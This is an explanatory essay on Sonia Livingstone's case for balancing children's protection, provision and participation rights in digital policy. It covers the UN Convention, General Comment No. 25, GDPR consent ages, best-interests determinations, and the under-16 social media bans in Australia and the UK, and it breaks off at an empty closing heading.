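# Sonia Livingstone on balancing children's protection, provision and participation rights in digital policy

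## The three kinds of children's rights and Livingstone's part in the debate

Sonia Livingstone is a professor of social psychology at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) who studies how children use digital media. She founded EU Kids Online, a research network that surveys children about their lives online. The network covers 33 countries, according to REPHRAIN's *Sonia Livingstone*, a biography from a British centre for research on online harms. She also directs Digital Futures for Children, a research centre that LSE runs with the 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for digital services designed with children in mind. Her staff profile, LSE's *Sonia Livingstone*, lists 23 books and a long record of advising governments and UN agencies. She is one of 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to UNRIC's *Protecting children in the age of AI*,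 a 2026 profile from the UN's regional information centre.

Livingstone argues that policy on children's digital lives should serve all the rights they hold under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child ("the Convention"), not only their safety. Governments and companies should protect children from harm while leaving them free to learn, play, look things up and speak for themselves. She developed this argument in articles published in 2016 and 2017. She is not arguing against safety measures. In *Children and young people's rights in the digital age*, Livingstone and Third (2017) wrote that they did not want the work on risk and safety "jettisoned".

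### The Convention

The United Nations adopted the Convention in November 1989, and it came into force the following year. Its 54 articles cover everyone under 18, except where national law sets an earlier age of majority. A state that ratifies it takes on legal duties towards every child within its jurisdiction. Every five years, the state must report to the Committee on the Rights of the Child, whose 18 independent experts monitor how states carry out those duties. The Convention has 196 parties. The United States signed it but is the only UN member state that has not ratified it, so the Convention does not bind the country where many of the largest digital platforms have their headquarters.

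The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child gave children a right to be heard, which two earlier declarations had not. The League of Nations' Geneva Declaration of 1924 had five points, including that adults must feed the hungry child, nurse the sick one and give children relief first in times of distress. The UN's declaration of 1959 added free education and play. Andrea Millwood Hargrave, a consultant on media policy, reprints parts of both declarations alongside her 2024 interview with Livingstone (Millwood Hargrave, in *Children’s rights in the digital age*). *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1990), an article from the months after the Convention's adoption, counted the right to be heard among the treaty's important innovations.

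### Protection, provision and participation

Lawyers and researchers usually sort the Convention's articles into three kinds. The table defines each kind and lists its main articles alongside some features of an ordinary video platform.

| Kind of right | What it gives a child | Main articles | On a video platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection rights | Freedom from harm, such as violence, sexual abuse and exploitation | 19 (violence, abuse and neglect), 34 (sexual exploitation) | Removal of violent videos, a button for reporting abuse, settings that stop strangers from messaging a child |
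| Provision rights | What a child needs to develop, such as education, health care and play | 24 (health), 28 and 29 (education), 31 (play and leisure) | Maths lessons, cartoons, captions, videos in minority languages |
| Participation rights | A say in matters that affect the child, and freedom to seek information, speak and associate | 12 (being heard), 13 (expression), 15 (association), 17 (information and media) | Uploading a video, commenting, searching for news, joining a channel's community |

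The Convention does not use these headings. The grouping is a customary reading of the treaty, and writers on children's rights commonly cite Thomas Hammarberg, a Swedish human rights advocate, who set it out in a 1990 article. It became popular, and introductory courses such as the Open University's *The 3Ps of children's rights* still teach it. But there was a competing four-part scheme from the start. The 1990 article mentioned above, which drew on a briefing kit from UNICEF and the campaign group Defence for Children International, divided the rights into survival, development, protection and participation. It put access to information and freedom of thought under development, while both usually count as participation in the three-way scheme.

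Some of the platform's features don't fit under a single kind of right. The recommendation system, which picks the next video, bears on all three because it can lead a child to a chemistry lesson, a political channel or something violent. A safety filter protects children, but it does so by cutting off information. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child addressed both features in *General comment No. 25* (2021), its guidance on how the Convention applies to the digital environment. The Committee said that recommendation systems should not put paid content ahead of children's own choices or their right to information. It also said that filters should block only harmful material, and that any limit on expression should be lawful, necessary and proportionate, with reasons that a child can understand.

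Privacy, which Article 16 covers, is the hardest right to place. It looks like a protection right, since it shields a child from companies that harvest data and from strangers who want to know where the child lives. But children also need privacy to speak and read freely. A teenager who knows that a parent sees every search may not look up a question about sex, and the Committee warned that careless monitoring can keep a child from reaching a helpline. If a parent is dangerous, privacy from that parent may keep the child safe. The anonymity that helps such a child can also hide an abuser, so the Committee asked for services that build in safety and privacy together.

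Scholars disagree about which of the three kinds of rights belong together. Livingstone and Third class provision and participation as positive rights, which someone has to fulfil, and protection as a negative right, which removes obstacles. *Children at the centre of safety* reports that the philosopher David Archard instead groups provision with protection. In his account, adults define both out of concern for children's vulnerability, while participation rests on respect for children as people who can act for themselves. Schooling fits both groupings, because adults must supply it, which makes it a positive right, and they also decide most of what it contains.

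This may be one reason why the debate often sets protection against "agency", a child's capacity to act and decide for themselves, rather than against participation. Livingstone and Third wrote in 2017 of ways to "enhance child agency", and in General comment No. 25 the Committee calls privacy vital to children's "agency, dignity and safety". Agency is a wider term than participation. A child who turns off location sharing is exercising agency, though hardly taking part in a decision in the sense of Article 12. Livingstone and Third also warned that adults can acknowledge children's agency only to burden them with responsibility for their own protection.

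The education researcher Ann Quennerstedt made a more thorough objection in *Children, But Not Really Humans* (2010). She argued that the "3 p's" hold back research on children's rights by leaving it with little theory, and she proposed using the general human rights vocabulary of civil, political and social rights instead. In her scheme, a child's freedom of expression is a civil right, as an adult's is, so people weighing it against another right can draw on a long tradition of argument about such conflicts. Her criticism is fair, because although the three kinds work well as a checklist, making it easy to notice that a safety law omits learning or speech, they give little help in deciding what to do next. Livingstone has nevertheless kept them, and the description of one of her projects in her LSE profile includes all three terms.

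### The general principles, evolving capacities, and risk and harm

Four general principles guide how every other article is read, whichever kind of right it concerns. The Committee's General comment No. 25 explains what each principle means online.

- **Non-discrimination (Article 2).** All children should have equal and effective access to the digital environment, which for some means free and safe access in public places. Discrimination also includes unfair treatment by automated systems that rely on biased data.
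- **Best interests of the child (Article 3).** Children's interests must be "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning them. Whoever assesses those interests should take account of all the child's rights, and should be open about the criteria.
- **Life, survival and development (Article 6).** States should protect children from threats such as sexual exploitation and incitement to suicide. They should also recognise that digital opportunities increasingly matter to children's development.
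- **Being heard (Article 12).** States should involve children when they make laws and policies on the digital environment, and should see to it that companies consult them when they develop products.

The 1959 declaration made the child's best interests "the paramount consideration", but the Convention makes them only *a* primary consideration, which leaves room for others, such as the rights of other people. The assessment of best interests has to cover information and expression as well as safety, so a government cannot show that a measure is in children's best interests merely by showing that it makes them safer.

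In addition to the four principles, Article 5 sets out the idea of evolving capacities, which means that children gain more say over their lives as they mature. The Committee described this process as gradual and uneven, since a child may be competent in one area and not yet in another. A twelve-year-old might handle a group chat easily but have no idea what a game does with their data. Whether a child or a parent should consent to the processing of the child's data therefore depends on the child's age and capacity, and parents' monitoring should be proportionate and loosen as the child grows up.

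Arguments about protection also depend on a distinction between risk and harm. Risk is the chance of harm from something a child meets online, and harm is damage that actually occurs. Livingstone and Third mark the distinction by writing of risks that children "encounter" and harms that they "experience". A survey that counts how many children have seen pornography measures risk. To measure harm, it would have to find out how many of those children were upset or suffered some lasting effect, and the two figures may differ widely. In her interview with Millwood Hargrave, Livingstone gave the example of an adult who may see a child's interest in sexual images as risky or harmful, when the child has nobody to ask about sex and is worried about their own development. She added that she was not recommending a free-for-all.

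The Committee sorts the risks into four types. Content risks come from what a child sees, such as violent videos. Contact risks come from people who approach the child, such as an adult seeking sexual images. Conduct risks arise from how children and others behave towards one another, such as bullying. Contract risks come from commercial arrangements, including gambling and the exploitation of personal data.

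### General comment No. 25

The Convention predates the public web, and its articles do not mention the internet. The Committee keeps the treaty usable by issuing general comments, each of which explains how the Committee interprets it on a particular subject. The Committee adopted General Comment No. 25 on 4 February 2021, as Livingstone (2021) reported at the time on the blog of the Digital Futures Commission, a research project she led. The comment was officially launched on 24 March, and Child Rights Connect welcomed it in *Adopted General Comment No. 25* as the first authoritative international legal document to recognise explicitly that children's rights apply online as well as offline.

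The Committee directs most of the document's demands at states. It asks them to require child rights impact assessments, which are studies of how a law, budget or product will affect children's rights, and to name one government body to coordinate policy. It also wants them to teach digital literacy from preschool onwards and give children free and confidential ways to complain. States should ban by law the profiling of children of any age for commercial purposes, which would affect the business model of any video platform that depends on targeted advertising. Companies have a responsibility to respect children's rights, but the Committee addresses them largely through governments. It says states should make businesses assess their effects on children, publish the results, meet high standards of privacy and safety, and explain their terms of service in language suited to a child's age. This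 applies to any business that affects children, even if its products were never meant for them.

The Committee reports that 709 children in 28 countries were consulted on the text, in addition to two rounds of comment from states, experts and others. In her interview with Millwood Hargrave, Livingstone gives the figures as over 700 children, 69 workshops and 27 countries. The UN gives general comments no budget, so the work depended on outside help, above all from the 5Rights Foundation. The document includes some of what the children said. They valued the internet for information and for finding out who they were, and they worried about what happened to their data. Some thought their parents' rules were too strict or too punitive. A group of this size, spread over so many countries, can't statistically represent the world's children, but it raised complaints that adults might not have thought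 of.

Accounts of Livingstone's own role differ a little. Millwood Hargrave writes that she "led the drafting group", her LSE profile says she "supported the drafting", and her 2021 blog post describes her as a member of the Steering Group. The three are compatible, since outside experts can prepare a text that only the Committee can adopt. She had also campaigned for a general comment on digital media, making the case for one in a 2017 report with Gerison Lansdown and Third for the Children's Commissioner for England. Because No. 25 is partly her work, it does not independently confirm her position. The Committee's decision to adopt it, after governments had had two chances to comment, is stronger evidence for her position.

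The Convention binds the states that have ratified it, but the Committee presents the general comment as an explanation of how they should implement the treaty, with guidance on the measures to take. Livingstone therefore went too far when she told Millwood Hargrave that general comments are legally binding. She was closer in 2021, when she called this one an "authoritative analysis". A government that disregards it can expect criticism when the Committee reviews its next report, but no penalty.

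In the same post, Livingstone wrote that rights "must not be ranked" and that states must find a balance that best serves children, individually and collectively. General comment No. 25 limits how states can strike that balance but seldom specifies what it should be. For example, the Committee asks states to consider measures for detecting child sexual abuse material on encrypted services, where messages are unreadable to outsiders, and insists that any such measure be lawful, necessary and proportionate. It does not say how much loss of every child's privacy a given gain in detection would justify. Such decisions call for a best interests determination, a formal procedure for settling which rights take priority when they conflict.

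## The argument against policy built on protection alone

Livingstone's case against protectionist policy, which treats keeping children from harm as the only or overriding aim, comes mainly from two works. In *Reframing media effects in terms of children's rights in the digital age* (2016), an article for the *Journal of Children and Media*, she asked whether researchers should study children's media use in terms of rights. Livingstone and Third then introduced a 2017 special issue of another journal, *New Media & Society*, on children's rights online. Livingstone did not number the steps of her argument, but the two works together support this reconstruction:

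1. Children's rights, and not only evidence of harm, should set the standard for judging their digital lives.
2. Adults readily support protection but dispute participation, so protection tends to win when the two conflict.
3. The people who govern the internet assume an adult user and treat the child as a vulnerable exception.
4. Measures that aim only to protect children therefore restrict their other rights, and nobody weighs the loss.

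Livingstone concludes that policy should serve all of children's rights, including safety. She and Third keep the safety agenda, writing that the spread of digital media was creating new risks, especially in the Global South, where children often go online before parents, teachers or lawmakers know what safe use involves.

### From media effects to children's rights

Media effects research measures how exposure to media changes attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. It developed around twentieth-century mass media, and much of it looked for harm from violent, sexual or commercial content. Livingstone opened her 2016 article with a conventional paragraph about this tradition, then rewrote it in the language of rights to show that the same subject could be approached either way. The table summarises her comparison.

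| | Media effects research | Children's rights research |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Explain how things are and why | Work out what children need for their well-being, and how to get there |
| Methods | Mainly experiments that isolate media as a cause | A mixture of methods, to study media as part of everyday life |
| View of the child | The product of outside forces, including media | Someone who acts and holds rights, and who may also be a victim |
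| Use in policy | Findings that policymakers mine for ways to regulate content, teach media literacy or reduce harm | Evidence combined with open argument about values, to guide law and promote rights |

To find out whether a violent video game is bad for ten-year-olds, an effects researcher might have one group play it and another group play something gentler, then compare how aggressively the two groups behave. A researcher working from rights would want that result too, since protecting children requires knowing what harms them, but would also ask what the children get out of playing, what else they have to play, and what they think of the game. Livingstone therefore wanted the rights framework to include effects research, rather than presenting the two frameworks as simple alternatives.

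Her comparison is a little hard on effects researchers. She described them as seeing the child as a product of outside forces, although she acknowledged in her opening paragraph that their models had come to include parents' involvement and children's media literacy.

To see which framework other researchers chose, Livingstone searched the archive of the *Journal of Children and Media*. Three times as many papers mentioned effects as mentioned rights, and twice as many mentioned risks. That might only have reflected the editors' priorities, so in July 2015 she also searched Google Scholar for work on children and the internet published between 2000 and 2014. "Risk" and "rights" appeared about equally often, and the share of publications containing both words rose from a third to a half. These counts are rough, as she admitted, and the search for "rights" may also have matched copyright notices.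 They show that many researchers wrote about risk without mentioning rights, but not that the field as a whole neglected rights.

Livingstone preferred the rights framework partly because, she argued, all research carries values and researchers should state theirs openly. The Convention offers a widely accepted statement of what children are owed. It also makes treating children well a legal duty for states instead of an act of charity. Campaigners had already used the Convention, and Article 17, on information and media, had prompted initiatives such as UNICEF's Oslo Challenge of 1999, which explicitly applied the Convention to the media.

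The historian Samuel Moyn has doubts about this kind of move. In a passage Livingstone quoted, he argued that nobody can get from announcing a right to securing it without making "controversial political choices". Most people would agree that children have a right to education online, but they would agree much less about who should pay for the laptops or whether schools may monitor how pupils use them. Talk of rights can make these look like technical matters. Moyn would prefer a smaller role for human rights. In *Reclaiming Human Rights* (2011), a review of Moyn's history of the subject, Robin Blackburn quotes Moyn's suggestion that they might offer only "minimal constraints on representative politics", leaving the rest to political contest.

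Livingstone and Third replied that people have to imagine a goal and build agreement on it before they can choose how to reach it. They added that an idealistic statement of rights is most useful where children lack those rights in practice, because elsewhere the public can rely on existing regulation. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rights talk is useless, but they concede Moyn's main point, since the political choices still have to be made. Livingstone had already moved partway towards his position in 2016, when she wrote that an agenda of removing obstacles to children's well-being is easier to justify than one that specifies the good life for children around the world.

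### Why protection wins support more easily than participation

Livingstone explained the difference in support with a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin distinguished negative freedom, the absence of obstacles and interference, from positive freedom, the power to direct one's own life. On this basis, Livingstone treated protection as a negative right, and participation and provision as positive ones. People can agree that nobody should sexually abuse a child without agreeing on what makes a good childhood. But saying that a child should take part in public life requires some idea of how children ought to live, and critics can ask whose idea it is.

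Protection and participation rights do not divide neatly into negative and positive freedoms. Berlin's negative freedom was above all freedom from interference by other people, and free speech is a standard example of it. A fifteen-year-old who wants to read about contraception on a public website needs no special service, only for people not to block the site. Protection, meanwhile, can require a great deal of work from moderators, social workers and police. Berlin's distinction therefore explains only part of the dispute over participation. Adults also doubt that children are competent to use these freedoms, a doubt they would not raise about an adult reading the same page.

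Critics also object that participation rights export a Western ideal. Livingstone restated their objection by asking who researchers are to assert that children should live by "a late-modern vision of participatory democracy". She saw the same problem with provision, where policies on education or play might impose a Western capitalist view of what is good for children, and cited Blackburn. He is an odd source for the objection because his essay is not about children and he defended the language of rights as a tool of emancipation, although he attacked Western governments for using human rights as a cover for war. He also faulted Moyn's minimal programme because it would do nothing about the forces behind global inequality.

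Other writers make the objection more directly. openDemocracy's *Are we really saving children* criticises campaigns against child labour and child slavery, describing the idea of childhood behind them as Western, liberal and romantic. Pupavac's *Punishing Childhoods* (2011) treats efforts to end corporal punishment as part of a "global governance of childhood" and raises problems with it. But efforts to end child labour and corporal punishment are forms of protection. If the ideal of a child who takes part in public life is Western, the ideal of a child who never works and is never smacked may be Western too, so the objection gives no reason to prefer protection to participation.

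Livingstone's answer was that a right can be universal when stated abstractly while its meaning depends on local conditions. She also pointed to what children themselves had said. In a consultation published in 2014, Third and four colleagues ran workshops with children aged 6 to 18 in 16 countries, speaking eight languages. Livingstone summarised their messages to policymakers:

- Access to digital media is a fundamental right, and lack of access is often children's biggest problem.
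- Children use digital media for similar and mostly positive purposes wherever they live, and exercise their rights to information, education and participation through them.
- Adults should balance risks against opportunities, so that children can learn to handle risk.
- When protection and participation conflict, adults should take account of how children see their own internet use.
- Children accept that rights bring responsibilities. They want adults to trust them and to involve them in policy.

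The children also found it easier to describe the risks of digital media than the benefits. The summary attributes this to the dominance of talk about risk, but an equally plausible explanation is that some of the children had encountered those risks.

This is reasonable evidence against the claim that only Western adults want children to have a say. It is weaker evidence of what children would ask for unprompted, because the consultation was about rights from the start and adults condensed the children's answers into messages. The children wanted help dealing with risk and a say in how much of it was acceptable; they did not ask for unlimited freedom.

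### The adult user and the vulnerable child

Livingstone and Third argued that the people who design, supply and govern the internet imagine its user as an adult. They observed that handbooks on internet governance rarely mentioned children except in connection with sexual abuse. In 2014 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, called for a bill of rights for internet users, and Italy, France and Brazil followed with their own initiatives. These efforts also gave little specific attention to children.

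They found two faults with treating the child as an exception. First, it makes adults look invulnerable, because people debating free speech imagine a user who always knows what to say and how to stand their ground. Second, it makes children look only vulnerable, so nobody considers their right to speak. In a blog post about the special issue, Livingstone and Third argued that adults lose out as well, since many people who are old, poor or disabled don't resemble the confident user either. Many adults also struggle to understand the terms of service that confuse children.

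Some free speech campaigners reply that children need no special mention, because human rights already include them and because governments use child protection as an excuse for censorship. Livingstone and Third accepted the point about censorship but answered that children do not enjoy these rights in practice. They argued that efforts to protect children "unthinkingly curtail their participation rights", and that children cannot contest this because they have no standing in the organisations that govern the internet.

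Their complaint that policymakers overlook children has dated, since general comment No. 25 now deals with children's digital lives at length and governments write whole laws about children online. Many of those laws are about safety, however, so their complaint that policymakers see children only as vulnerable has held up better.

Three studies in the special issue show what a focus on vulnerability can miss. Kath Albury examined "sexting", the exchange of sexual messages and images. Adults who sext can appeal to free expression and privacy, but online safety lessons for teenagers rely on what she called "gendered pedagogies of shame and regret". Teenagers' sexual experiments, once mostly unseen, now leave traces that parents, schools and police can find. Some sexting is coerced and images can spread, so teenagers do need protection, but shaming a girl whose boyfriend forwarded her picture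 does not protect her. Albury argued for norms that would allow young people consensual sexual expression, a right that Livingstone and Third described as still contested.

Meryl Alper and Gerard Goggin compared the Convention with the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. According to Livingstone and Third's summary, they argued that the children's treaty rests on non-discrimination and implicitly treats vulnerability as a deficit in the child. The disability treaty rests on inclusion, which directs attention to how society, and now the internet, limits what people can do. An online space that adults have made safe may still be useless to a child who cannot operate it. In a blog post summarising the work, Alper put the number of disabled children at 93 to 150 million, nearly 80% of them in the Global South, where only 5 to 15% of people who need assistive technology have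 basic access to it. She also warned that a focus on digital rights could itself reinforce the non-disabled child as the norm, so the rights framework could have the same fault that Livingstone and Third found in internet governance.

Lupton and Williamson (2017), in *The datafied child*, reviewed the devices that collect data about children from before birth through the school years. They found little evidence that anyone had developed specific instruments to safeguard children's rights against this monitoring. Parents often lead the monitoring, for example by giving companies data about a pregnancy or a baby's sleep without understanding how the companies will use it. Researchers have since caught up somewhat, and Smith, Shade and colleagues list several later studies in *Children as Data Subjects*. The case complicates any contrast between protection and freedom, because these children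 need more protection from companies, and sometimes from monitoring that adults carry out in the name of care.

Policies made in the name of children's rights can also have unintended consequences. In a 2014 article that Livingstone cited, the children's rights scholar Karl Hanson warned against research that obscures them. *Reinventing children's rights* (Hanson, 2022) contrasts an "aristocratic" approach, in which experts and powerful organisations campaign on children's behalf, with a "grassroots" one that starts from children's own claims. One of Hanson's examples is the campaign against child marriage, which treats every marriage under 18 as forced. He cited research with young people who said the decision to marry was their own. The researcher argued that the campaign overlooks their capacity to decide.

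Hanson's criticism partly supports Livingstone, because most of his targets are protection programmes. But it also applies to her, since a UN document that outside experts help to draft looks more aristocratic than grassroots, even when its drafters consult children. In 2016 she replied that researchers should examine the consequences of interventions based on their work, above all where people apply ideas from the Global North in the Global South with little adaptation. This advice is sensible, but it leaves adults in charge of judging the consequences.

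### The rule on parental consent

Livingstone and Third's main legal example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They wrote that it required under-16s to have verifiable parental consent to use "information society services" (roughly, commercial online services). They also wrote that it was "effectively banning many" from social networks, games and health forums.

Article 8 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground for processing a child's personal data. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *What are the rules about an ISS and consent* that companies do not always have to get consent, but must meet extra conditions if they choose to rely on it. Article 8 sets the age at which children can consent for themselves at 16, but lets each member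 state lower it to as little as 13. If a child is younger than that age, the company must make "reasonable efforts" to check that a parent has agreed.

If a video platform relies on consent, a 14-year-old who wants to join needs a parent's agreement in a state that kept the age at 16, but can consent for herself in a state that chose 13. If the platform relies on another legal ground, such as a contract with the user, Article 8 does not apply, although the rest of the regulation does. The UK chose 13 in *Child's consent in relation to information society services* (2018), a section of its Data Protection Act. The journal accepted Livingstone and Third's introduction in October 2016, six months after the EU adopted the regulation, so the option of a lower age was already there for them to mention.

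Their example of health forums also needs qualifying. Under Recital 38 of the regulation (GDPR.eu, *Recital 38 Special protection of children's personal data*), parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. The UK wrote an exception of this kind into its statute. A helpline for worried teenagers would presumably qualify, but a forum where they swap advice might not.

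The example still holds in a weaker form after these corrections. For a child whose parent refuses, is absent or is abusive, a requirement of parental consent may work as a ban. A child who asks permission also reveals to the parent what they want to read, so a rule meant to protect children's privacy from companies can reduce their privacy at home. Once a parent agrees, Article 8 itself places no further limit on how the company uses the data. In the Rathenau Instituut's *eLaw professor*, a law professor identified a possible conflict between the regulation, which aims to protect children, and the Convention, under which all their rights are relevant.

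Another weakness is that the regulation's drafters let each member state pick an age from a permitted range without saying how to weigh protection against participation. The age can therefore differ between two states, although a 14-year-old is equally competent in both. Livingstone and Third drew attention to this lack of ground rules, crediting the legal scholar Milda Macenaite, who wrote about the regulation in the special issue.

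But the Convention's list of rights does not supply the missing rules either. Another study in the special issue concerned adopted children, who have a right to privacy and a right to know their origins. Social media help them look for their birth parents, and also help troubled or abusive birth parents find them. The list includes both rights without specifying which an adoption worker should put first. Livingstone acknowledged in 2016 that researchers must examine the conditions under which rights conflict, and the consultation added that children's own views should count, but neither point provides a method for deciding. The argument so far shows that a policymaker who considers only safety has left something out, but it cannot show that a particular safety measure is wrong. Livingstone's position therefore depends on the best interests determination.

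### Research, advocacy and 5Rights

In 2016, Livingstone distinguished between studying children's rights and campaigning for them. She called the case for children's rights research stronger than the case for advocacy, and said her own preferred approach "stops short of direct advocacy". She wrote that all these approaches were legitimate, provided that researchers stayed alert to the complexities of each. She also invited advocates to anticipate the unintended consequences of their actions.

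Her later work is closer to advocacy. In 2017 she helped make the case for a general comment on digital media. In *A children's rights approach to risk and opportunities in a digital world*, Livingstone (2021) listed taking evidence to policymakers to "demand change in the interests of children" as one of her field's strategies. Her research centre, Digital Futures for Children, partners with the 5Rights Foundation, a campaigning charity.

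Working with campaigners gives research a route into policy that a journal article seldom has, but it also brings Livingstone closer to the role she was cautious about in 2016. The partnership does not show that the centre's findings are biased. Still, when the centre's researchers evaluate a measure that 5Rights has campaigned for, readers have good reason to look for a second evaluation by people with no stake in the campaign.

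## Settling conflicts between rights, and the test of under-16 social media bans

Livingstone sets out her method for settling conflicts between rights in *The best interests of the child in the digital environment* (2024), a report she wrote with Nigel Cantwell, Didem Özkul, Gazal Shekhawat and Beeban Kidron. They took the method from General comment No. 14, the UN Committee's 2013 guidance on best interests, and worked out what it would require of governments and digital companies. The 5Rights Foundation, which Kidron founded, paid for the research.

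### When a determination is needed, and who makes it

Livingstone and colleagues reserve best interests determinations for cases where a child's rights conflict with each other, where there are competing ways to uphold them, or where someone else's interests conflict with the child's. Most decisions do not need one. For example, no other right of the child competes with birth registration or protection from torture, so a state should simply provide them. A determination can concern one child, a group such as disabled children, or children in general, as decisions about a large platform usually do.

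The state makes the determination. It could give the job to a ministry, a regulator or a children's commissioner, provided that the body is independent and has the power to make companies comply. A company can't do it, because its own income may depend on the answer, but it has to supply some of the evidence. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The company carries out a child rights impact assessment of its product, drawing on children, civil society, public bodies and academics.
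2. The state's body assembles a team from several professions, which gathers everything relevant to the decision. General comment No. 14 asks for a "non-hierarchical" list of considerations, so no right starts ahead of the others.
3. The body consults the children concerned. If the measure affects children as a group, it hears a representative sample.
4. It decides which rights take priority in this case, explains how it weighed them, and answers for the outcome.

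The body may overrule children if following their wishes would jeopardise their best interests, but it must then document its reasons, explain them clearly and, where appropriate, allow a review. The children quoted in the report recognised the trade-offs. A Year 8 pupil in Essex said that the game Roblox would be a lot safer without its chat feature, but much less fun.

### Misuses of the phrase, and Meta's framework

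Livingstone and colleagues wrote the report partly because companies and governments had begun to use "best interests" loosely. They warn against five misuses. Some people treat the phrase as a substitute for the Convention, when it is only one of the treaty's principles. Others decide what is best for children on their own authority, without evidence or consultation. Some apply one rule to all children regardless of age and capacity. A company may also pick the right that suits it and neglect the rest. Finally, people may invoke best interests unnecessarily, as when they apply the phrase to protection from abuse, which is a right that already creates obligations and can sound negotiable when described this way.

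The report's main example is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which wrote a "best interests of the child framework" for its product developers. Livingstone and Özkul (2024) quote its six considerations, which include providing safe, age-appropriate environments, supporting young people's privacy, and putting their well-being ahead of business goals.

The report objects chiefly to Meta writing the framework at all, since determining best interests is a job for states. It also criticises the framework for referring to families, parents or guardians in three of its six considerations, since they cannot take over the company's responsibilities, and for not mentioning known harms or the likely long-term effects of using the products. To show that it puts children before profit, Meta pointed to private accounts by default, a tool that prompts teenagers to take a break, and limits on messages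 from adults. Livingstone and colleagues accept that these are valuable but note that none limits how the company makes money from children's data. Livingstone and Özkul also asked whether Meta's parental tools, which show parents whom their teenager follows, are consistent with its promise of privacy.

The complaint about parents is the weakest of these. The Convention gives parents a duty to guide their children, so a framework that left parents out would be incomplete. The complaint about money is stronger, because it concerns the one change that would cost Meta money.

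### Weighing rights, and weighing children against others

The procedure has two steps. The state body first weighs a child's rights against one another to decide what would serve the child best. It then weighs that result against the interests of others, such as parents, companies or the state. General comment No. 14 gives the child's interests "high priority" in the second step, so a company's lost revenue does not carry the same weight.

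Public argument about social media often confuses the two weighings. If a ban stops a 14-year-old from seeing videos about self-harm and also from joining a climate campaign, both effects belong in the first weighing. The second includes a platform's lost advertising revenue, the relief of parents who are tired of arguing about phones, and the inconvenience to adults who must prove their age. A ban that mainly gave parents peace of mind might still be good policy, but a government could not defend it on the grounds that it served children's best interests.

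The report says that when exploitation is at stake, a determination will "invariably lean towards" protecting the child. This large concession to protection is hard to reconcile with a list that has no hierarchy, or with Livingstone's own statement in 2021 that rights must not be ranked. It is also broader than it looks, because the report counts economic exploitation, and Livingstone regards the platforms' use of children's data as exploitative. On that reading, protection would take priority in nearly every dispute about social media.

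The concession is limited by a further requirement to look for the form of protection that burdens children least. The report suggests, for example, that strict privacy rules for companies may be a better way to keep children safe than parental surveillance. This moves the dispute from whether to protect children to whether a less burdensome measure would protect them equally well.

The procedure sets out who decides, whom they must consult and what they must write down, but it doesn't assign weights to the competing rights. Two conscientious regulators could follow every step, read the same studies and still disagree about whether 14-year-olds should have TikTok accounts. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, made a related complaint when it sued California over a law on children's data, calling terms such as "best interests" inherently subjective. Livingstone and colleagues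 reply that an independent determination is designed to eliminate the subjectivity. A determination can spare companies from guessing what the term means, but the regulator still has to make a judgement, which others can inspect and challenge.

### Australia's ban after a year

Australia's ban took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, but does not penalise children or parents. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, judged that the law covered ten popular services: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

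The regulator is also running a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. It surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the ban and about 1,000 of them three months after it began. The table gives some results from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) and accompanying statement.

| | Before the ban | Three months in |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
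| Under-16s using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Children who thought that those without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed | 22.6% | 17.3% |

Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, and 65.4% thought the ban had not affected them, unsurprisingly given how many had kept their accounts. Of those who still had an account, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. The early results therefore show how weakly platforms applied the ban, but not how a well-enforced ban would help or harm children.

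A smaller study by the University of Newcastle in Australia had similar results. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds had encountered an age check, most often a request to state their age or supply a photo. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account.

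Surveys of children are a better guide to how many are still on the platforms than counts of closed accounts, because one child may have several accounts and can open another. The counts look far more impressive, however. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Is an under 16 social media ban the right course* gives a total of 4.7 million closed accounts. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by December 2026.

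The ban is still in force. The regulator is investigating whether platforms took reasonable steps, and in June 2026 the government said it was considering a tougher law. In November the High Court heard separate challenges from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, as McGuirk (2026) reported in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*. The group argues that the ban infringes the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. A government lawyer called the ban a modest and justified curb on that freedom. The Straits Times mentioned no ruling when it covered the case on 6 December.

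### The UK's plan

The House of Lords voted for a ban in January 2026, and the House of Commons rejected it two months later, according to Debating Matters' *Social media should be banned for under 16s* (2026). Keir Starmer's government then held a consultation from March to May, which drew more than 115,000 responses, and announced a ban on 15 June. His successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept the plan. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) says that ministers were laying the regulations before Parliament on 8 December and that the ban will start on 26 May 2027.

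The UK ban will cover platforms that show users one another's content if they also have an infinite feed, or if they combine prominent interaction between users with persuasive features such as visible likes or recommendation algorithms. The government expects it to cover most of the services on Australia's list, along with Discord and Pinterest. Messaging apps, music services and educational platforms will stay open to children. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, will publish the full list in May.

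### The case for age limits

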